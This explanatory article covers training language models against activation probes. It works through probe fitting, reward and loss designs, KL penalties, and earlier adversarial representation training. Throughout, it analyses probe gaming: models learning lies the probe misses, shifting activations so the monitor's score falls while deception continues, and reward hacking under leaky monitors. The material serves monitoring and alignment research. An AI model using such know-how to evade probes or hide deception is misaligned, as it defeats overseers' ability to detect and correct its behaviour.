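# Training Language Models Against Activation Probes

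## What it means to train a model against a probe

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it writes, it computes lists of numbers called activations, which can contain information that doesn't appear in the text. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is lying or cheating on a task. So far, developers have mostly used probes as monitors. Google DeepMind uses them in public versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

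To train a model against a probe, a developer uses the probe's scores on that model's activations as a training signal, so that responses with bad scores become less likely. If the probe is meant to detect lying, this training may make the model lie less. But it may also lower the score without reducing the lying, and a developer who looks only at the score cannot tell which has happened.

### Activations and how a probe reads them

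A language model is a stack of layers, each of which computes one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token. A model with 80 layers therefore computes 16,000 vectors for a 200-token response, and a probe has to turn these into a single number.

The developer starts with labelled responses, some good and some bad. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used 500 responses from a small model, Gemma-3-1B, and labelled the toxic ones with an existing text classifier. The developer then chooses a layer, usually by trial. Wehner and Fritz fitted a separate probe at each layer and kept the one at layer 20, which did best on validation data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

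That still leaves one vector per token, and the developer has to pool them. The simplest methods average over all tokens or keep only the last one. More elaborate probes learn which tokens to weight, or take the highest-scoring stretch of text. The right choice depends on the property being detected. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect conversations in which a lot is at stake for someone, which often requires considering the whole exchange, and last-token probes consistently did badly. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a very long prompt, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring tokens instead.

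Call the pooled vector h. A linear probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. An optimiser fits w and b by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is −log(score) for a bad response and −log(1 − score) for a good one. Scoring a bad response at 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while scoring it at 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes affect the fit most. The language model's weights do not change at this stage.

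The probe flags a response when its score is above a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad responses that the probe flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good responses that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A third measure, the AUC, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a random bad response above a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

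A probe can have a high AUC and still miss many cases at a strict threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUC above 0.95 on development data, but at 1% FPR it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases in their tests. The best language-model monitor they compared it with caught 55%. The actual FPR can also exceed the limit a developer sets. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold meant to keep the FPR under 10% produced an FPR of 18.7% on test data from AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. Another dataset had only 23 independent good examples, too few for the method to set any threshold.

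Probes are also fragile when the data change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short prompts failed on long ones. This is a problem when a probe is used for monitoring, and a worse one when it is used for training, because training gradually changes the model's responses and therefore the data the probe has to work on.

### Why a developer would train on the score

The plainest reason to use a probe is that it adds only a little arithmetic, since the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of language-model classifiers with similar accuracy, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate about a millionth for theirs. Capturing the activations also adds almost no delay. On a 7-billion-parameter model, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports no detectable delay for single requests and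 0.067% for batches of eight.

Such savings matter more in training than in most other uses, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the model tries. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels, Nanda and colleagues (2025) ran 200 training steps with 256 responses each, or about 51,000 responses per run. Fitting the probe is also cheap. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labeling 500 responses for a probe that later served as a reward cost about $2.43. Storing activations can offset some of the savings. Wong and colleagues needed a fifth GPU for the runs that stored them, and those runs took about three and a half hours instead of three.

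The other reason to use a probe is that it might reveal what human ratings and the model's own text do not. Human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model (a network trained on their ratings to predict which answer people would prefer) can end up rewarding flattery. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) argues that a probe can detect such behaviour where human feedback fails to discourage it. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model's activations can track a concept that the model cannot accurately put into words. Lying draws the most interest. Readers may be unable to tell from an answer's text whether it is true, but *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that linear probes in earlier work caught 95 to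 99% of deceptive answers in test scenarios, at a 1% false positive rate.

This second reason is weaker when anyone can see the misbehaviour in the output, because a probe then adds little. The forum post *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* argues this from an experiment on cheating in checkable tasks. Its author expects probes to help most with hidden forms of cheating, but reports that models almost never produced these during training, so the probe had almost nothing to catch.

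### One round of the loop

The developer begins a round by sampling responses from the model or taking existing ones. These must include bad examples, which may be scarce. Wong and colleagues' starting model cheated, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its answers, so they took their bad examples from models that had learned to cheat in earlier runs and recorded the starting model's activations on those texts.

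The next step is to label a small part of the data accurately, because good labels are expensive. Cundy and Gleave had about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response, and used the true labels for 5% of them. They fitted a logistic probe to these examples at the middle layer and the last token, and set its threshold for a chosen false positive rate or true positive rate. The probe then scored the remaining 95%. A careful, expensive labeller judges the responses that the probe flags, and a cheaper labeller who prefers the deceptive responses judges the rest. The model is then trained on the resulting labels.

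After training, the developer has to find out what changed. The training probe, whose scores were used to train the model, is unreliable for this because training acted directly on those scores. The developer can also use held-out probes, which are fitted separately on the original model and never used for training, and a retrained probe, which is fitted to the model's activations after training. If the training probe's AUC has dropped but the held-out probes' AUC has not, the change is probably specific to the training probe. If the held-out probes fail too but a retrained probe works, the information is still in the activations in a different form. If a retrained probe also fails, that suggests that no linear probe at that layer can detect the property any more, though it may just mean that too few bad responses remain to fit one.

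A probe may also keep working only because training barely changed the model's activations. In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes from the original models lost at most 0.002 AUC on versions trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The activations of those versions were almost identical to the originals, so the run didn't really test whether the probes would survive a change in activations.

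None of these probes measures how often the model lies. To measure that, the developer must check the model's behaviour without relying on its activations. Cundy and Gleave had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether the answers contradicted the facts given in the prompt, and its verdicts agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

After the checks, the developer either stops or refits the probe on fresh responses and repeats the process. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a close parallel. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that an old reward model may no longer be adequate once training has changed the policy (the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses). So they kept retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

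### Four places where the score can enter

The most direct place is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce given texts, and the loss is the negative log of the probability that it assigns to them. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's output:

total loss = text loss + λ × probe score

Here λ sets how much the probe counts, and they found 1 to be a good value. The probe stays fixed while the model's weights change. The gradient (the direction in which to change each weight) passes back through the probe into the model, so the update acts directly on the activations.

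Probe scores can also be used to label preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on fixed pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model, which is usually the model before DPO training. It gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses per prompt and used the one with the lowest toxicity score as the preferred response and the one with the highest as the rejected response. The probe is used only before DPO begins, and in standard DPO the model generates no new responses during training.

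Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it produces as it learns. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, the model writes several responses to one prompt and each receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO saves memory because it needs no additional network to predict rewards.

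A probe can supply the whole reward or a penalty subtracted from it. Prasad and colleagues used probe scores as a reward for correcting false claims, and read the activations from a frozen (unchanged) copy of the starting model. Wong and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty whenever their probe flagged cheating.

Both reinforcement learning and DPO usually hold the policy near its reference model. Reinforcement learning does this with a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which is calculated from the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. The average of this log over the policy's responses is zero when the two models agree and grows as they drift apart. Training multiplies the average by a coefficient, beta, and subtracts the result from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of response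 on which the reward model is accurate, and the same reasoning applies to probes.

Finally, the score can be used to select responses. Wong and colleagues removed flagged responses from the batch before the update, which they call screening. Screened responses don't push the policy in any direction, so they lack the push away from cheating that a penalty can provide. Papadatos and Freedman used a milder form of selection. They subtracted a weighted sycophancy score from the ordinary reward, had a model write up to 32 answers to each question, and kept the answer with the highest total. This best-of-N procedure changes no weights, so the model can't adapt to the probe. Selection can still favour answers that the probe misjudges, and more so as N grows.

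### What happens to the lies that the probe misses

Take 1,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe with 80% TPR and 1% FPR.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 9 | 891 | 900 |

By the usual standards this is a good probe. It catches four lies in five, and 80 of its 89 flags are correct. (If only 10 of the thousand responses were lies, its flags would be less reliable, because it would catch 8 lies and flag about 10 honest responses.) The developer penalises the 89 flagged responses. The 20 missed lies keep their full reward, and if raters prefer them to the truth, they earn the highest reward in the batch.

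Cundy and Gleave assign a reward of 1 to a truthful response, −1 to a lie that the probe catches, and 2 to a lie that it misses. If the probe catches 80% of lies, the average reward for a lie is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, compared with 1 for a truthful response. If the probe missed lies at random, training would teach the model to stop lying.

The probe computes its score from the activations, and it may consistently give low scores to some kinds of lie. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to one prompt: two truthful, one caught lie and one missed lie, with rewards of 1, 1, −1 and 2. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 1.09. The truthful responses each get an advantage of 0.23, the caught lie gets −1.61, and the missed lie gets 1.15, five times as much as a truthful response. The update therefore makes the missed lie more likely. If the probe also misses similar lies, more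 of them appear in the next batch and the effect compounds. How far this goes depends on how often such lies occur initially and how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point.

Even random misses by a monitor can lead a model to learn to cheat when the penalty is too small. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, a simulated monitor missed 10% of the cheating in a set of programming problems. Cheating answers received a reward of 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, for an average of 0.8, while honest but wrong answers received 0.5. Cheating therefore had a higher average reward than honest failure, and the run ended with a high rate of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended.

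Cundy and Gleave connect this danger with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The law is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This danger is also the main reason the practice is controversial. One critic, whom Wehner and Fritz cite, named the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique".

Suppose the same probe flags 10 responses in a new thousand after training, down from 89. The model may have stopped lying, in which case the 10 flags are the 1% of honest responses that the probe still wrongly flags. Or it may still lie 100 times in a thousand, with 9 false flags among the 900 honest responses and only one lie caught. The number of flags is the same in both cases, but in the second the TPR has fallen from 80% to 1%. The second case is probe gaming, which is a fall in the probe's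 score without a matching fall in the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. Mixed cases are also possible, where lying falls by half but the score falls by nine tenths. Calling this gaming doesn't imply that the model intends it, since an update rule that favours whatever earned the most reward is enough to produce it.

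## What the mathematics predicts

How readily training produces probe gaming depends on whether the probe's score is part of the loss or the reward. A score in the loss acts directly on the activations, while a score in the reward normally acts only on the probabilities of responses. The gradients of the two objectives show why this difference matters, and a third calculation shows how much a KL penalty can restrain a policy.

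### With the probe in the loss

In symbols, the loss that Wehner and Fritz used is L = L_LM + λ·p(h), where L_LM is the text loss and p(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b) is the probe's score. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = ∂L_LM/∂h + λ·p(1 − p)·w

Gradient descent moves the activation h against this gradient. The probe's contribution to it always points along w, the probe's weight vector, and only its length varies. This contribution contains no term for lying or toxicity, so it is the same whether a step against w makes the model honest or leaves its output unchanged.

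The gradient's length is greatest at a score of 0.5, where p(1 − p) is 0.25. At a score of 0.99, p(1 − p) is only about 0.01, so the responses that the probe flags most confidently get almost no push. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a different penalty, max(0, 1 + w·h + b). Its gradient also points along w, but its length stays constant until w·h + b has fallen to −1, after which it is zero.

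In practice the optimiser changes the model's weights, and h moves as a result. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to those weights. A small step of size η on the probe's term moves h by

Δh = −η·λ·p(1 − p)·J·Jᵀ·w

The mathematics predicts that training against the probe will lower its score. To first order, a gradient step can't raise the score, because wᵀ·J·Jᵀ·w is a squared length and so can't be negative. But the matrix J·Jᵀ can turn the change in activations away from w, and the model's behaviour may change too. Whether the behaviour improves or worsens depends on how the model connects it to the score.

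Suppose a model has only two activations, h1 and h2, and lies when h1 + h2 is large. Its lies are at (2, 1) and its honest responses are at (−1, 1). These differ only in h1, so a probe fitted to them uses only h1. With w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the probe scores the lies at 0.88 and the honest responses at 0.27.

Suppose we now train this model to reproduce texts that contain lies, with a penalty on the probe's score for those texts. The text loss holds h1 + h2 at 3, because producing the lies requires that sum, while the penalty pushes h1 down. Lowering h1 and raising h2 by the same amount reduces the penalty without increasing the text loss. Moving from (2, 1) to (−1, 4) lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.27 and leaves the sum at 3. The model lies as before, but the training probe now gives its lies the same score as its honest responses. If the activations for honest responses have not changed,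 a retrained probe can detect the lies again from h2, which is 4 for lies and 1 for honest responses.

The probe can fail well before that point. At (−0.5, 3.5), a lie scores 0.38. A threshold of 0.5 would miss every such lie, even though each still scores above every honest response and the AUC is 1. Wehner and Fritz suspect that fine-tuning also lowered the scores in their own runs but mostly kept their order, so that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

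Without the text loss, the penalty alone would move the lies from (2, 1) to (−1, 1), where the honest responses are. The gaming in this example therefore comes from the conflict between the penalty and the text loss, which rewards the lies. The penalty alone would work only because h1 is one of the causes of lying. A probe may instead have found a number that only correlates with lying, and lowering that number would not make the responses honest. Prasad and colleagues distinguish between information the activations contain, which an accurate probe can show, and information the model uses, which can be shown by changing the activations and seeing the behaviour change.

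*Alignment via Training Against Probes* suggests that training against a probe often moves the activations to the good side of the probe's boundary without removing the unwanted behaviour. This happened in its experiments with a fixed probe, even though they used no harmful text as a training target. The loss contained only the probe penalty and a KL term that kept the model close to its original outputs on harmless requests.

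In the same experiments, training did reduce the behaviour when the probe was updated after every model update, and the toy case suggests a possible reason. A probe refitted from scratch at (−1, 4) would read only h2. Its penalty would push the lies back towards (2, 1), where the original probe would have caught them, and the cycle could repeat. Moving between these two points would not lower the score of a probe that weights h1 and h2 equally, because that score falls only when their sum falls. A probe updated gradually from its current weights, as in these experiments, may pass through such mixtures. This is a conjecture based on two dimensions, and real models have thousands. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) extends the theory slightly, to a two-layer linear model, and derives when a concept drifts under such training and when it resurges.

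### With the probe in the reward

In reinforcement learning the developer wants to raise the expected reward. Write θ for the model's weights, π(y) for the probability of response y and R(y) for its reward. If the probe reads the activations of the model in training, both π and R depend on θ. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all responses, and the product rule gives its gradient:

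∇E[R] = Σ ∇π(y)·R(y) + Σ π(y)·∇R(y)

Since ∇π = π·∇log π, both sums are averages over the model's own responses:

∇E[R] = E[R·∇log π] + E[∇R]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives this formula for any quantity that depends on the parameters both through random sampling and directly. The first term changes how often the model gives each response. The second changes the reward for a response without changing its text. When the reward comes from a probe, it does this by changing the activations the probe reads.

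In the toy example, the second route can raise the reward more than a large cut in lying. If the reward is minus the probe's score and the model lies half the time, its average reward is −0.575. Lying only 10% of the time raises this to −0.33. Moving the activations of the lies to (−1, 4) raises it to −0.27, even though the model still lies half the time.

Ordinary policy-gradient training never takes the second route directly, because it treats the reward as a number and differentiates only log π, which drops the second term. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the classic version, REINFORCE, assumes the reward does not depend directly on the weights. That assumption holds when a program checks the answer, but not when a probe reads the live model. In the probe's case, the algorithm follows only part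 of the true gradient, and this error is useful.

Schulman and colleagues say that sampling "blocks" the path from the parameters to the cost. A probe on the live model adds a second, unblocked path, from the weights through the activations to the score. Scoring the responses on a frozen copy of the starting model removes this second path. The reward then depends only on the text, so ∇R is exactly zero and the remaining term is the whole gradient. Prasad and colleagues used this safeguard. It can add little computation when a run already has a KL penalty, because the reference model is often the same starting model and has to process every response anyway.

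The safeguard also removes some of the access to the policy's internal state that made probes appealing. A probe on a frozen copy measures how the starting model represents text that another model wrote, so it is in effect a text classifier. If the policy learns during training that a claim is false and makes it anyway, the frozen copy's activations may not reflect that the claim is false.

There is some direct evidence that the missing term matters. In reward-hacking experiments, *Shaping & Monitoring Models* found that letting gradients through the probe's score substantially degraded the original probe, even where training suppressed the hacking. Refitting a linear probe restored detection. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, cite the same work for the finding that the original probe stays largely reliable when training uses its score without a gradient.

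Dropping the term removes direct pressure to change the activations under a given text. The first term still multiplies ∇log π by the reward, regardless of why the reward is high. Lies that the probe misses therefore still gain probability, including when the probe runs on a frozen copy.

The policy's activations also shift during training, because the weights that make one response more likely also produce the activations for all the others. Bottman and Oblomkov measured such a shift in runs with no probe in the reward. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and deliberately rewarded it for claiming, without a valid proof, that the statement follows. In ten runs honesty collapsed, and the model made that claim for most of the statements that did not follow. A probe fitted before training still separated statements that followed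 from those that did not, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original threshold it misclassified 55 to 98% of those that did not. In the runs that ended honest, the probe's accuracy stayed at 91% or more.

Ordinary model updates can do similar damage. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that refitting a probe after an update changed its AUC by a median of at most 0.01, but the old threshold no longer gave the target false positive rate.

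The size of the drift is harder to judge. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared probes fitted before and after GRPO and found an average cosine similarity of 0.44 between their weights, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This alone is weak evidence, because Wehner and Fritz found an average similarity of only 0.25 between ten probes fitted to different samples from one unchanged model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* also compared the activations directly, which is stronger evidence, and found a similarity before and after training of 0.99 at the first layer and 0.49 at layer 28. Other reinforcement learning runs, such as the preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, have barely moved the activations. A developer whose old threshold has failed should therefore compare the run with one trained without the probe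 before concluding that the probe was gamed.

### Where a KL penalty would leave the policy

For a fixed reward it is possible to work out exactly which policy the KL-penalised objective favours. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the derivation. For a single prompt, with π0 as the reference model, the task is to choose probabilities π(y) that maximise

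Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y))

while the probabilities add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier c takes care of that condition. Differentiating with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

R(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1) + c = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum keeps the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it in control theory to work by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, which researchers on language models largely rediscovered.

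Comparing two responses removes Z:

π*(lie)/π*(honest) = π0(lie)/π0(honest) × exp((R_lie − R_honest)/β)

Cundy and Gleave chose rewards of 2 for an undetected lie and 1 for an honest answer, a gap of 1. At a beta of 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of the lie against the honest answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At a beta of 1, it multiplies them by 2.7. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without the penalty, the objective does not refer to the starting model. The best policy then gives only the highest-reward responses.

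The table applies the formula to two imaginary starting models, one that lies in 1% of its responses and one that lies in half of them. The probe catches 80% of the lies in both cases, and a caught lie earns −1.

| Starting model | Beta | Honest | Caught lies | Missed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | before training | 99% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| | 1 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| | 0.1 | 2.2% | about 0% | 97.8% |
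| Often lies | before training | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| | 1 | 60.5% | 6.6% | 32.9% |
| | 0.1 | 0.02% | about 0% | 99.98% |

A strong penalty preserves the starting model's behavior, which helps if that model is honest. The model that often lied at the start still lies in about 40% of its responses at a beta of 1, and the probe now misses most of these lies.

The formula also gives the beta below which missed lies outnumber honest answers. This critical beta is the reward gap divided by the natural logarithm of the starting model's odds of giving an honest answer rather than a missed lie. For the mostly honest model, those odds are 495 to 1 and the critical beta is 0.16. A probe that missed one lie in a hundred instead of one in five would lower it only to 0.11. At the optimum, a modest change in beta can therefore matter as much as a twentyfold improvement in the probe. In Cundy and Gleave's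 runs, both a stronger penalty and a more accurate detector favoured honesty.

These values of beta do not carry over from one run to another. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing beta by ten, and standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the standard result that any policy falls short of the best achievable value of the objective by beta times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. For the mostly honest model in the table, a policy that never lied would fall short by 0.38 at a beta of 0.1 and by only 0.007 at a beta of 1. At a beta of 1, training could therefore gain very little by finding the missed lies.

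A real run does not reach the optimum and may stop far from it. Cundy and Gleave point out that undetected lying remained the best policy under their rewards, yet some of their runs ended in honest models. One reason is that reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model writes. Suppose an undetected lie starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000. By the formula, it would make up 18% of all responses at the optimum with a beta of 0.1. But a run of 51,000 responses, the size of Wong and colleagues' runs, would probably never sample it unless training on other responses had already made it more likely.

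Even after such a lie appears, progress can be slow. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the average push from one GRPO group when the model chooses between two verdicts. It is proportional to

(n − 1)·q·(1 − q)·(reward gap)

where n is the number of responses in the group and q is the probability of the honest verdict. They left out the usual division by the standard deviation. The push is strongest when the model is evenly split. With q at 0.999 it is about 250 times weaker, because nearly every group contains only honest verdicts and offers nothing to compare.

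GRPO also departs from the objective in the formula. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that GRPO scales the gradient differently for each problem, so the combined update over many problems can point in a different direction from the true gradient. Zhang and colleagues found that its KL penalty also doesn't match the objective when the responses come from an older version of the policy, because the penalty lacks the weighting to correct for this.

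Finally, the derivation assumes that each response has a fixed reward, which is true when the probe reads a frozen copy of the model. If the probe instead reads the model being trained, the rewards change as the weights change, and so does the optimum.

The formula is best read as describing what the reward favours. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same optimum, so if DPO and GRPO produce different models from the same preferences, the difference must come from how each method trains the model.

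### Three ways for the score to fall

The average probe score can fall after training for three reasons. The model may behave better, it may behave the same but write different text that the probe scores lower, or its activations for the same text may have changed. All three can happen in one run, and a developer can measure them separately.

Suppose a model lies in half of its responses before training, and its lies have an average probe score of 0.88 and its honest responses 0.27. The average over all responses is 0.575. After training, the average score on the model's own activations is 0.322.

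The developer first counts the lies with a judge that does not use activations, and finds that they have dropped to 40% of responses. At the old average scores, this drop alone would lower the overall average to 0.514. Next, the developer runs the new responses through a frozen copy and applies the original probe. The frozen copy hasn't changed, so any further fall must come from the text. The lies now score 0.70 on average and the honest responses still score 0.27, which gives an overall average of 0.442. Finally, the developer runs the same responses through the trained model. The text is identical, so the remaining fall, to 0.322, comes from the activations.

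| Source of the lower score | Check that isolates it | Average score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better behaviour | Count bad responses without using activations | 0.575 to 0.514 | 0.061 |
| Different text, same behaviour | Score the new responses on a frozen copy, separately for good and bad ones | 0.514 to 0.442 | 0.072 |
| Different activations, same text | Score the same responses on the frozen copy and on the trained model | 0.442 to 0.322 | 0.120 |

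In this example, less than a quarter of the improvement in the score reflects better behaviour. If the frozen copy had supplied the training scores, the last 0.120 would not have counted towards the reward, and the developer could treat it as a side effect. If the probe had been in the loss, the developer would have reason to check that 0.120 first for gaming.

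## Earlier adversarial training of internal representations

In the mid-2010s, before today's language models, researchers trained networks against classifiers that read the networks' activations. They did this to make the networks ignore something about their input, such as which dataset an image came from or who wrote a tweet. They kept updating each classifier while its network trained, so their work is the clearest case of a probe and a network training together over a whole run.

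### A network and a classifier in one loop

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, wanted to train a network on labelled data of one kind (the source domain) and use it on unlabelled data of another kind (the target domain). In one experiment, the source domain was about 500,000 images of numbers generated from computer fonts, and the target domain was photographs of house numbers. A network trained only on the font images can come to rely on features that the photographs lack.

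Their network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a vector of activations. A label predictor reads the number from that vector, and a domain classifier, which is in effect a probe, estimates which domain the image came from. If L_label and L_domain are the losses of the two classifiers, the objective is

E = L_label − λ·L_domain

The extractor and the label predictor adjust their weights to make E small, while the domain classifier adjusts its weights to make E large. Because of the minus sign, the domain classifier raises E by making fewer mistakes, and the extractor lowers E partly by causing more of them. This is a minimax objective, and training looks for a saddle point, where neither side can improve its result by changing only its own weights. With a learning rate μ, the updates to the extractor's weights θ_f and the domain classifier's weights θ_d are

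θ_f ← θ_f − μ·(∂L_label/∂θ_f − λ·∂L_domain/∂θ_f)

θ_d ← θ_d − μ·λ·∂L_domain/∂θ_d

Standard training software is designed to minimise the same loss for every part of a network. Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) worked within this constraint by introducing the gradient-reversal layer, which sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the activations unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass. A single backward pass can therefore train the classifier to identify the domain while training the extractor to make that harder.

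Early in training, the domain classifier's gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues raised the extractor's λ gradually, using λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of the run completed. λ is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the run and 0.99 halfway through. It did not scale the domain classifier's own updates.

The method depends on updating the classifier. Against a fixed classifier, the extractor could raise L_domain by swapping the sides of the boundary on which fonts and photographs fall. The classifier would then be wrong every time, but anyone who reversed its answers could still tell the domains apart. A classifier that is still training learns the swap, so the extractor loses its advantage. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* used a similar loop, updating its probe after every model update.

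Ganin and colleagues justified their method with a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. It bounds the error on the target domain by the error on the source domain plus a distance between the domains, along with terms for sample size and for how well any single predictor could do on both. The distance depends on how well the best classifier in a chosen class can separate the two sets of activations, but the training loop has only one classifier, which it improves a step at a time.

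To check the result, they fitted new linear classifiers to half of the activations and measured the error ε on the other half. They converted this error into a distance, 2·(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it makes no mistakes. Adversarial training lowered the distance on a set of product reviews. This is evidence that the training removed some information about the domain, at least as far as linear classifiers can measure it.

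The benefit for the task itself varied. On the house numbers, the method closed almost 80% of the gap between training on fonts alone and training on labelled photographs. The product reviews covered twelve pairs of domains, such as DVDs and electronics. The method beat an ordinary network of the same design on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two, and it gained at most 2.2 percentage points.

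Gradient reversal spread quickly. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) lists uses in object detection and several other image tasks. It also reports a criticism that a single domain classifier aligns the two domains only as wholes and ignores the clusters within each. The survey describes a later design with a domain classifier for each block of the network.

### What a new classifier recovered from the activations

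The same method looked useful for fairness, because a network's decisions can't depend on a person's race if its activations contain no information about race. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes such information.

Elazar and Goldberg used two sets of tweets. One had 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, with race labels that earlier researchers had inferred from the users' locations and wording. The other had 160,000 for training and 10,000 for development, written by 436 users of known gender and age group. They trained a small recurrent network to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that guessing any attribute would give 50% accuracy.

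When the sentiment network was trained only to predict sentiment, a classifier fitted to its activations predicted the author's race with 64.5% accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg then added an adversary, a classifier trained through a gradient-reversal layer. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to around 50% and stayed there, and it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. By that measure, the network's activations no longer encoded race.

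They then stopped training the network and fitted a new classifier, called a retrained probe, to its activations. The probe had the same architecture and used the same training and test data as the adversary. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results, with the adversary near 50% each time.

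| Task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information in every case, though very little about gender. Some information remained even in the tweets the network had trained on. New classifiers fitted to 90% of those tweets reached between 58.1% and 64.3% accuracy on the other 10%, so overfitting to the training tweets does not fully explain why information remained. Elazar and Goldberg also found that when the new classifiers consistently identified the race of a tweet's writer, the tweet tended to contain rarer words. They suspected that training had updated the network too rarely on those words to remove what they reveal.

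They then strengthened the adversary in several ways. For race in the sentiment network, adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units did no better than the original with 300. Raising λ didn't help either, and at λ = 5 the network failed to learn sentiment at all. Leakage was 57.4% with two adversaries at once, which is worse than with one, and 54.8% with five. With ten, the network failed to learn the main task. Neither restarting the adversary at intervals nor giving it more layers helped.

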